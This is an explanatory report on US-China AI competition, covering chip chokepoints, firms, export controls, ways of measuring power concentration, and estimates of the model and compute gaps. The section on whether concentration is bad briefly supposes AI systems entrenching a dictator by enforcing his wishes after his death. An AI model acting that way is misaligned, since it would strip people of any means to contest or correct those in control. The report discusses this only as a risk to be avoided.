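# US-China AI Rivalry and the Concentration of Power

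## The two rivals, the chip supply chain and the story so far

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its main competitor. Their firms build most of the world's strongest general-purpose models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* counts 45 notable models released by American developers in 2025, 31 by Chinese developers and fewer than ten by those of any other country. Both governments promote their own firms, restrict what the other side may buy and court third countries as customers. The contest overlaps with older disputes over trade, Taiwan and military power in Asia. Advanced AI runs on specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so the location of those companies also shapes the contest.

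Much of the debate about this rivalry concerns power. AI might give one country power over others, give a government or a few firms power over everyone else at home, or leave most of the world dependent on two suppliers. Each outcome would depend on who controls the inputs used to build AI models.

### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given time. Like nearly all current AI systems, it is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The model learns its abilities through training instead of having them written in by hand. A training program runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from its target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights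 encode what the model has learned. The finished model is a very large file of numbers, which anyone who obtains it can copy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of an AI model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which produces a model with broad knowledge but unpolished outputs. In post-training, they refine the model by training it on chosen examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program confirms are correct, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Finally, they add software around the model (a chat window, web access, safety filters, tools for operating a computer) and release it.

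Running a trained model, known as inference, takes the same kinds of chips as training it. For a decade, most progress came from larger training runs. More recently, developers have also improved models substantially by letting them work longer on each question. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and AI agents plan and carry out whole tasks with little supervision. Both use more computing power per request, so a developer still needs chips after training, and needs more as it gains customers.

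Compute, the computing capacity used to train and run models, is therefore the input that governments watch most closely. Data supplies the patterns that a model learns. Talent means the researchers and engineers who decide what to try, and the two countries' talent pools are connected. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones.

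Energy matters because data centres draw power on the scale of cities. Rhodium Group projects that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres if they used American hardware, more than double the projected American capacity. However, Huawei's flagship server system needs 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same computing power. If that ratio holds, China's supply would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia data centres.

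In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* put the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The buildings and chips cost far more than any single model. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) puts American private investment in AI in 2025 at almost $300 billion, and an infrastructure programme that China was reportedly preparing at $295 billion. These sums are not directly comparable, because the American figure covers one year of private investment, while the Chinese figure covers five years of building in which state-backed bodies play a much larger part.

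The inputs also depend on one another. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's shortage of talent stems from its shortage of compute. Rhodium Group explains that a laboratory with few chips runs few experiments, so its researchers learn less, and the best of them leave for places with more compute.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets it cut off a customer at any time. It can instead publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, but it cannot then recall them. The leading American firms mostly keep their best models closed, while China's leading developers have favoured open weights.

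Distillation is a second way for ability to spread. A developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. This can take little data. The *International AI Safety Report* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. Distillation also works on closed models, because training requires only the teacher's outputs. It cannot directly advance the frontier, since it relies on an existing teacher, but it can help others get near it.

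Recursive self-improvement means AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, so that advances in AI lead to faster advances. Rhodium Group sees an early form of it in the frontier laboratories, which already use their own models to develop the next ones faster.

### The chip supply chain

No country controls every step between a chip's design and a working data centre. Several steps are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that a state can deny others access.

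The chain begins with design. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games and perform many simple calculations at once, as neural networks require. Google designs its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), and obtains them through the American firm Broadcom, which the research institute Epoch AI estimated shipped roughly 800,000 in a recent quarter. China's main designer is Huawei, a telecommunications company whose AI chips are called Ascend. In early 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power within China, at least by the chips' rated speed, after official Nvidia exports paused. Designers everywhere rely on specialised circuit-layout software, on which the United States and its partners have a monopoly.

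Nvidia and Google own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. The foundry's most demanding tool is the lithography machine, which projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), the shortest wavelength in commercial use. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) also gives ASML more than 60% of the market for older deep-ultraviolet machines and Japan over 90% of the market for the light-sensitive coatings, but it is an unsigned market analysis and so a weak source for exact shares. The tools that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers come mainly from American and Japanese firms such as KLA and Tokyo Electron, though the Chinese toolmaker Naura has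 grown larger than either in China. According to Rhodium Group, foreign suppliers still hold about three quarters of the Chinese market, and factories depend on them for spare parts and maintenance long after buying a machine.

Chip fabrication centres on Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, and its main rival is Samsung of South Korea. The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area and uses less power. TSMC and Samsung are moving most of their capacity to 2 nanometres and below. China's leading foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), makes its advanced chips at 7 nanometres. It has no EUV machines, so it has to expose a layer several times to print fine features, which raises costs and lowers the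 yield, the share of chips that work. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity at processes finer than 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC.

AI processors need data delivered quickly, so they sit beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with very wide connections to the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply roughly 85% of HBM, and the American firm Micron supplies the remaining 15%. Access to HBM limits China's AI chip production separately from fabrication. Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese foundries could make enough processor dies for between 1.2 million and 6 million Ascend chips in 2027, depending on yields and on how much capacity goes to them. Each chip would still need HBM, and American export controls (legal limits on selling listed goods, software or services to named countries or buyers) now bar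 its sale to China. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of working memory, was aiming to mass-produce a generation of HBM called HBM3 in 2026, but Rhodium Group considers the plan unproven. Taiwanese firms do most of the specialised work of joining processor and memory in one package.

The finished chips go into data centres, warehouses of servers with their own power supply and cooling. Five American companies often grouped as "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of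 the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. A Chinese company can also rent capacity in a data centre abroad instead of importing chips, an arrangement known as remote access.

China controls chokepoints at the other end of the chain, in raw materials. Rhodium Group finds that it is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials. China also produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which is used in the cores of the fibre-optic cables that link servers, and refines nearly all of the world's dysprosium and terbium, two rare earth elements in the strong magnets used in chipmaking tools, robots and electric motors. New rare earth mines outside China take about eight years to open.

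### The firms and the agencies

Three American companies lead in developing frontier models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceX also develop large models. SpaceX bought the AI company xAI and runs the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Nvidia sells chips to most of these companies. In November 2026, AsiaOne's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to step down* (2026) reported that Nvidia's long-serving chief executive was leaving and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, would take over for the time being. In the policy dispute, Nvidia has pressed for freer chip sales to China and Anthropic for tighter controls, and both have money at stake.

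On the Chinese side, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (with its Kimi models) and Zhipu AI (GLM) are specialist AI developers, while Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent and ByteDance are internet companies with AI divisions. Huawei, SMIC and CXMT account for most of China's effort to make advanced chips domestically.

In Washington the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces export controls. Congress can write controls into law, and the Defense Department matters as a buyer. BIS does not always write the rules it issues. According to its press release for the latest chip rule (BIS, 2026), the text came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. The release also uses the term "super intelligence" chips. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, after a summit in September 2026,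 the White House said the two presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The term refers to existing technology, whereas researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field.

In Beijing, the Communist Party's leadership sets long-term strategy, and the State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into national plans. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial policy and telecommunications. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs China's own export controls, including those on rare earths, and the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services offered to the public.

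### Chronology

- July 2017: China's State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030.
- October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that competed with leading American models and, as Al Majalla puts it, cost a fraction of the amount to train.
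- July 2025: The White House published America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national strategy.
- August 2025: The State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through China's economy and government.
- October 2025: MOFCOM announced licence requirements for foreign-made goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths, then postponed them for a year under a trade truce.
- May 2026: Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, the first of their three meetings that year.
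- June 2026: The US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).
- 16 November 2026: BIS filed a rule on remote access to American chips, which took effect three days later, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records.
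- 19 November 2026: On the day the rule took effect, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, in the account of China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), agreed to map out an action plan for stable relations.
- December 2026: The two presidents expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, as Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported from Shenzhen.

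## What it means for AI to concentrate power

Owning chips or models matters politically when it helps someone get their way. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this to AI and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. AI-derived power is the part of that ability that comes from controlling AI systems or their inputs.

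Power in this sense differs from success and resources. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026) points out that the United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, yet few people would call it the weaker side. Resources bring power only in the right circumstances. A data centre full of chips gives its owner no influence over a neighbour that doesn't need anything the chips can produce. Counts of chips and models are therefore only indirect evidence about power.

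Power can also work without open conflict. *The AI Power Disparity Index* reviews two forms that political scientists added to Weber's: keeping an issue off the agenda, and shaping what people want so that they never object. Both are relevant to AI because many people now get information and advice through AI systems that a few companies design.

### Where AI-derived power comes from

The broadest source of concentrated power is economic output. Large projects have always needed many people, who could bargain or refuse to take part. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a careers-advice charity, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. If AI can do most of that work, whoever controls the AI needs fewer people's consent. Income would also move from workers to the owners of capital, who are fewer. An essay on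 the web forum LessWrong, also called *Extreme power concentration*, argues that this would happen even if several countries had equally good AI, because it results from automation rather than from anyone's lead in AI.

AI could also concentrate military power by replacing soldiers and officials, who can refuse or delay orders, with drones and software agents that might do neither. A cyberattack on an automated military could let the attacker take control of its weapons as well as disable them, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

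AI can also make it easier to watch people and to change their minds. A government that once needed an informer to follow each dissident could have a model read everyone's messages. The LessWrong essay cites a British government study in which AI models were more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert human canvassers.

Finally, an actor gains power by controlling something others cannot do without. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains why even a very cheap input can matter. Doubling the price of an input that accounts for 0.1% of a chip's cost raises the chip's cost by only 0.1%, but if the supplier withholds that input, nobody can make the chip. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

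### Power shifts and concentration

Power shifts when the ranking of actors or the gap between them changes, and it concentrates when fewer actors hold more of the total. Suppose two countries hold 60% and 40% of the world's AI compute. If they swap places, the ranking changes but concentration does not. If each government instead merges its AI companies into one national project, concentration rises steeply even though the gap between the countries stays the same.

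Whether rank or the size of the gap matters more depends on the field. Kitchen distinguishes winner-take-all contests, in which even a narrow lead can bring most of the benefit, from contests in which it matters how far ahead the leader is.

Concentration can occur at several levels:

- Between states, one country or a few come to hold a growing share of the world's AI-derived power.
- Within a state, the government, its leader or a few firms come to hold a growing share of the country's AI-derived power.
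- From states to firms, companies gain power that governments used to hold, including governments of countries where the companies are not based.

Spending gives some idea of how far power has moved towards firms. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of American government spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. He adds that large companies could cut a weaker state off from data, compute or models during a dispute over tax or regulation.

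A single event can change the concentration of power between states and within them in opposite directions. For example, a country that catches up with the leader by putting all its AI laboratories under one ministry spreads power between states but concentrates it at home. Rivalry can give governments a reason to centralize their laboratories in this way.

### A worked example

Economists and competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of each holder's squared share. If one holder has everything, the index is 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same value, so an index of 0.25 corresponds to four equal holders.

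Consider an imaginary world in which two countries own all the AI compute.

| Split between the countries | Developers in each country | Index | Equivalent number of equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Five equal firms | 0.10 | 10 |
| 90/10 | Five equal firms | 0.164 | 6.1 |
| 50/50 | One national project | 0.50 | 2 |
| 90/10 | One national project | 0.82 | 1.2 |

In the first row, ten firms hold 10% each, and ten times 0.1² is 0.10. In the second, five firms hold 18% each and five hold 2% each, which gives 0.162 plus 0.002. In the last row, 0.9² plus 0.1² gives 0.82. (If only the larger country merges its firms, the result is 0.812.)

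Going from an even split between the countries to 90/10 multiplies the index by 1.64, while merging five equal firms into one in each country multiplies it by five. The way each country organises its AI industry can therefore matter more than the gap between the countries. This is partly a result of how the index is calculated. If the countries hold shares *a* and 1 − *a*, and each has *n* equal firms, the index is (*a*² + (1 − *a*)²)/*n*. The numerator can only rise from 0.5 to 1, so even complete dominance by one country could at most double the index. Mergers have no such limit, since merging twenty equal firms into one in each country multiplies the index by twenty.

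The answer also depends on whether countries or firms count as the holders. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index exceeds 0.18. Counted by firm, the 90/10 world with five firms on each side falls below that threshold, even though one country has 90% of the compute.

Actual data show the same divergence. Akimitsu calculates an index of about 0.05 for the organisations that released frontier models in 2025. When releases are grouped by country, the index rises from about 0.30 in 2023 to about 0.55 in 2026, though the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released by July. Release counts are also a crude measure because they weight minor and major models equally.

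Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated among companies than economic output is. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of world economic output. The five American hyperscalers, including Google, together owned 71% of AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Those shares imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of squared shares) of at least 0.115 by company and at least 0.50 by the owner's country.

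### Control, dependence and the ability to act

An index of chip ownership can leave out the companies that use the compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, probably more than any other AI developer, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Because both companies rent their chips, they would have almost no share in an index of owners. They still decide what to train on those chips, though the owners could in principle refuse to renew their contracts.

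Firms that look separate may also answer to one authority. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* argues that Beijing can direct its technology companies towards national goals in a way that Washington cannot. If Beijing had full control of its firms in the 50/50 world with five firms on each side, China's five would act as a single holder, and the index would be 0.30 instead of 0.10. But the party's control is partial and varies by issue, so the right figure would lie between the two.

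Dependence is also hard to judge from shares of compute. A country with no AI compute of its own may be fairly safe if it can choose among many suppliers, but very exposed if it has only one. A supplier of a mineral needed to make AI chips may be able to stop their production without owning any chips itself.

Even a strong position may be hard to use. Kitchen writes that policymakers often judge their position correctly but overestimate what they can do with it. Coercion also encourages its targets to find ways to avoid it. His example is American financial sanctions, which have prompted calls for payment systems that do not rely on the dollar.

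### Three hard cases

If two equally strong autocracies each had a single AI project under its leader, power would be evenly split between the states but almost completely concentrated within each. Each leader would have reason to fear the other, and this balance might protect both states from conquest, but it would not give their citizens any say. A measure based only on the gap between the countries would miss the concentration within them.

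If a dominant country has many competing AI firms, its citizens and businesses can switch between suppliers, and no company can dictate terms to everyone else. Competition may protect foreign customers less, because a single government can order all the firms to stop serving them. The brief American order in June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models applied to only one company, but it showed that Washington could use this power.

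The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tests whether a government can replace a firm it relies on. Claude was the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Early in 2026, Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's terms because it feared the military might use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rivals were behind in specialised government uses. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quoted a contractor who expected the change to be costly.

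A firm's power over its government grows with the time and cost of replacing the firm. The US government did manage to replace Anthropic. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete. In October, Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month after its own deadline. Anthropic's hold over the department therefore lasted months, and it ended because other companies could supply a substitute. The outcome might have been different if Anthropic had been the only capable supplier.

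The courts disagreed on how far the government could go. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that an appeals court had sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one, while a judge in California had earlier found a parallel action illegal. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's concern that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do national-security work. That concern suggests that developers have a form of control that counting chips would not measure, because they can shape how a model behaves when customers use it.

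### Whether concentration is bad

The most familiar objection to concentrated power is tyranny. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979. People willing to seize power may be unusually cruel or selfish, and well-meaning rulers may change once nobody can remove them. Even a kind ruler would leave most people with no say in their future. A small group would also make decisions from a narrower range of values and might never have to question its mistakes.

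AI could make such a system unusually hard to undo. Strikes work because employers need workers, and uprisings often succeed because soldiers refuse to fire. Both would have little effect if machines did the work and the fighting. AI systems might also go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator dies. Stead and Hobbs therefore reserve the term "extreme" for cases in which a small group uses AI to gain power, severely disempowers most people and entrenches the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest it. Ordinary market dominance does not meet that standard, but it can be a step towards it because a rich firm has the means and motive to seek political influence.

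There is a serious case for some concentration of power. A sole AI developer would have less reason to cut corners on safety. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers. Restricting the most dangerous abilities to one actor would make it harder for terrorists to use AI to build a biological weapon. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the more modest argument that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several, because each of the two knows where the main threat lies.

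80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better safety techniques could reduce the same dangers without a single ruler. The process of concentrating power could also be more dangerous than the result. If both rivals believe that the winner will hold power permanently, each has more reason to take risks or strike early. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all others.

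The stabilising arguments also do not show that those who control AI must be unaccountable. Keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists requires limits on access, but courts, a legislature and outside inspectors could still oversee the people who have it. Reducing the pressure to race requires fewer competitors or an agreement among them, but neither requires a leader whom nobody can remove. Spreading AI widely is not necessarily safe either, since it may put powerful tools beyond anyone's supervision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that the effects of concentrating or spreading AI depend on accountability and on whether people can challenge the decisions of those in control.

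## How far ahead the United States is, and how a lead is measured

The gap between the United States and China in AI depends on whether it is measured by the ability of their models, the amount of compute they have, or how widely their firms and governments use AI. In late 2026 most estimates put the best American models three to nine months ahead of China's, and American compute at roughly seven to nine times China's. Evidence about use is thinner, and some of it favours China.

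### Model capability

Researchers usually express a lead in models as a length of time. They combine scores from several benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) into one index. They then find the first day a leading model reached the trailing model's score. The lag is the time since that day.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method on 3 December 2026 to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the top score to 368.

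The lag depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days, and it grew by a day every day afterwards because no stronger open-weight model came out. Moonshot had first released the model in October, without its weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a test report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Counting from that first release, the lag was between one and two months.

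Averages over many releases are steadier. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, compared with its estimate of about three months in October 2025. Over a longer period, *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the same look-back method to another Artificial Analysis index and shows the gap narrowing from a peak of 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months with GLM-5.2, from China's Zhipu AI, in mid-2026.

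A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI's figure of four months corresponded to eight points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or about two points a month. If the leaders gained four points a month instead, a rival that stayed eight points behind would seem to be only two months behind. Progress also comes in jumps. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November, five points above the previous record. At two points a month, that increase is equal to about two and a half months of progress.

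The gap is wider for some skills than for others. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, found that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In AISI's later tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, on three simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

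All these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly a comparison of China with the United States. Among models that anyone can download, China is ahead. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost three months further back than Kimi. The figures may also miss China's best models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards keeping their strongest models proprietary, though Anthropic has a commercial stake in how people see the gap.

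Unreleased models are a further source of error. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Forethought, mentions a release that OpenAI cancelled. A ranking of publicly available models leaves both out. If American developers hold back more than Chinese ones, the true gap is larger than the public one, but outsiders have no good way to check.

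Scores can also mislead because a developer can train a model on material that resembles a well-known public test, which raises the score more than the model's general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight whose questions are private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers tuning their models to public tests could explain the difference, although the two groups of benchmarks may also require different skills. A bias of the same size in Raschka's figure would mean correcting it from three months to about seven. Dan Wang's estimate in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution, is six to nine months.

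### Compute

A lead in models can vanish quickly if a rival distils them or steals their weights. Data centres are much harder to copy, which is why Parrack argues that compute is the real American advantage. Published estimates of the compute advantage vary widely. They include those from Parrack, Anthropic, Epoch AI, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which models American policy choices up to 2030, and Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026).

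| American to Chinese compute | What the ratio compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading laboratory on each side | Parrack |
| About 7 to 1 | Compute that has gone into each country since 2022 | Bogaart and colleagues |
| About 9 to 1 | Each country's total AI compute | Parrack |
| 6 to 1 up to 12 to 1 | Compute in the United States against all compute open to Chinese firms, forecast for 2027 under different policies | Rhodium Group |
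| About 11 to 1 | Compute available to each side if Washington tightened its restrictions | Anthropic |
| About 25 to 1 | Nvidia's output against Huawei's | Somala and Bye |

The highest ratio describes production, while most of the others describe chips already in place. Anthropic likewise puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis gives the same percentages, based on the generous assumption that Huawei will make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. But the two companies' output doesn't show how many chips each country has, because China's stock includes Nvidia chips that its firms bought or smuggled in, and American developers also use chips from Google and Amazon.

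Production still matters a great deal because most computing capacity is new. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 60% of all capacity is less than a year old (1 − 1/2.5). Suppose the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10, in line with their shares of the capacity added worldwide since 2022. A year later, their combined stock would be 205 units, 123 of them new. If the United States added 25 new units for every one China added, China would get about five, and the ratio of US to Chinese compute would rise from 7 to about 13. China can also import chips and rent capacity, so the actual change should be smaller.

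Rented capacity accounts for another part of the disagreement. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying the *South China Morning Post*, puts the compute that China reaches through foreign clouds in 2026 at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing hardware. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s at 0.76 of an H100 each. Counting only chips in China would therefore miss a very large part of the compute that Chinese developers can use. Rhodium Group includes rented capacity in its Chinese figure, but its American figure covers everything installed in the United States, so capacity that a Chinese firm rents there could be counted for both countries.

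Parrack's two figures differ because 9 compares countries and 3.5 compares laboratories. Both can be correct if the Chinese laboratory has about 2.6 times as large a share of its country's compute as the American one has (9 divided by 3.5). That is plausible, since American capacity is spread over several frontier developers and a large cloud business.

All such estimates rest on indirect evidence. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite pictures and inferred that four buildings held 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They then used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside, and estimated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000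 H100s in operation, with an error range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power, but the true ratio could be anywhere between 8 and 31 even if the Colossus figure is exact.

### From compute to research speed

With more compute, a laboratory can run more experiments at once and put more AI systems to work on its own research. But progress doesn't rise in proportion, because many steps depend on earlier ones. For example, researchers often need the result of one training run before they can plan the next. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold compute advantage lets an American laboratory progress about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one with equally capable models.

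A simple way to extend this estimate is to assume that research speed grows as a fixed power of compute:

speed ratio = (compute ratio)^α

With Parrack's numbers, α is ln 1.9 / ln 3.5, or about 0.51, so speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. Doubling the speed would take nearly four times the compute. If the United States put its whole nine-to-one compute advantage into a single research effort, that effort would be about 3.1 times as fast as a Chinese effort using all of China's compute.

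The exponent is uncertain, and the result changes a good deal with it:

| Exponent α | Speed ratio from a 3.5-fold edge | Speed ratio from a 9-fold edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 9 |

A low exponent would be right if waiting for results is the main obstacle, and a higher one if AI systems do so much of the research that compute substitutes for people. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI improves, which would raise the exponent. The compute ratio matters less than the exponent. With an exponent of 0.51, a compute ratio of seven to one instead of nine to one lowers the speed advantage only from 3.1 to 2.7.

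How each country divides its compute can matter more than either number. Parrack considers a case where China pools its compute and the United States does not. If five American laboratories split their country's compute equally, each would have 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project but would work only about 1.35 times as fast. They could recover some of the lost speed by sharing results. The American advantage also shrinks if China uses more of its compute for research and less for customers. Doubling the research share would cut a 3.5-fold advantage to 1.75-fold, and the speed ratio to about 1.3.

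The record of model releases gives a rough check on all this. If an American laboratory worked 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one, and neither learned anything from the other, the Chinese laboratory would need a year to match a little over six months of American progress, and the lag would grow by almost six months every year. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag rose by only about one month between October 2025 and May 2026. The most likely explanation is that followers learn from leaders through published research and distillation. Anthropic credits talent, evasion of export controls and distillation with keeping Chinese laboratories close. It's also possible that compute speeds up research less than Parrack supposes, or that the compute gap between individual laboratories is too recent to show in the models.

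### From compute to AI workers

Running a finished model differs from research because each copy can serve a customer without waiting for another to finish. Twice the compute can therefore run about twice as many copies. On this basis, Parrack converts the nine-to-one compute ratio into nine times as many AI workers for civilian or military tasks.

Parrack calls a ninefold American advantage in compute "something of a floor". Suppose China has one unit of compute and spends half of it on research, while the United States has nine units. If the United States also spends half a unit on research, it has 8.5 units left, 17 times what China has left. This assumes that only one American laboratory matches China's research spending. If three did so separately, they would use 1.5 units and the ratio would be 15.

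The number of workers is proportional to the number of chips only if several other assumptions hold. Both sides' models must need the same compute for a given task. If Chinese models needed half as much, the American advantage in workers would fall from a factor of 9 to 4.5. American data centres also serve customers abroad. If a third of their capacity served foreign customers and all of China's served domestic users, the American advantage in domestic work would be a factor of 6. Counting chips by their rated speed causes an error in the other direction. Epoch AI built a separate index for running models because, as Bogaart and colleagues explain, newer chips can improve at this work by much more than their rated speed suggests. The side with newer chips may therefore get more work out of each unit of rated speed.

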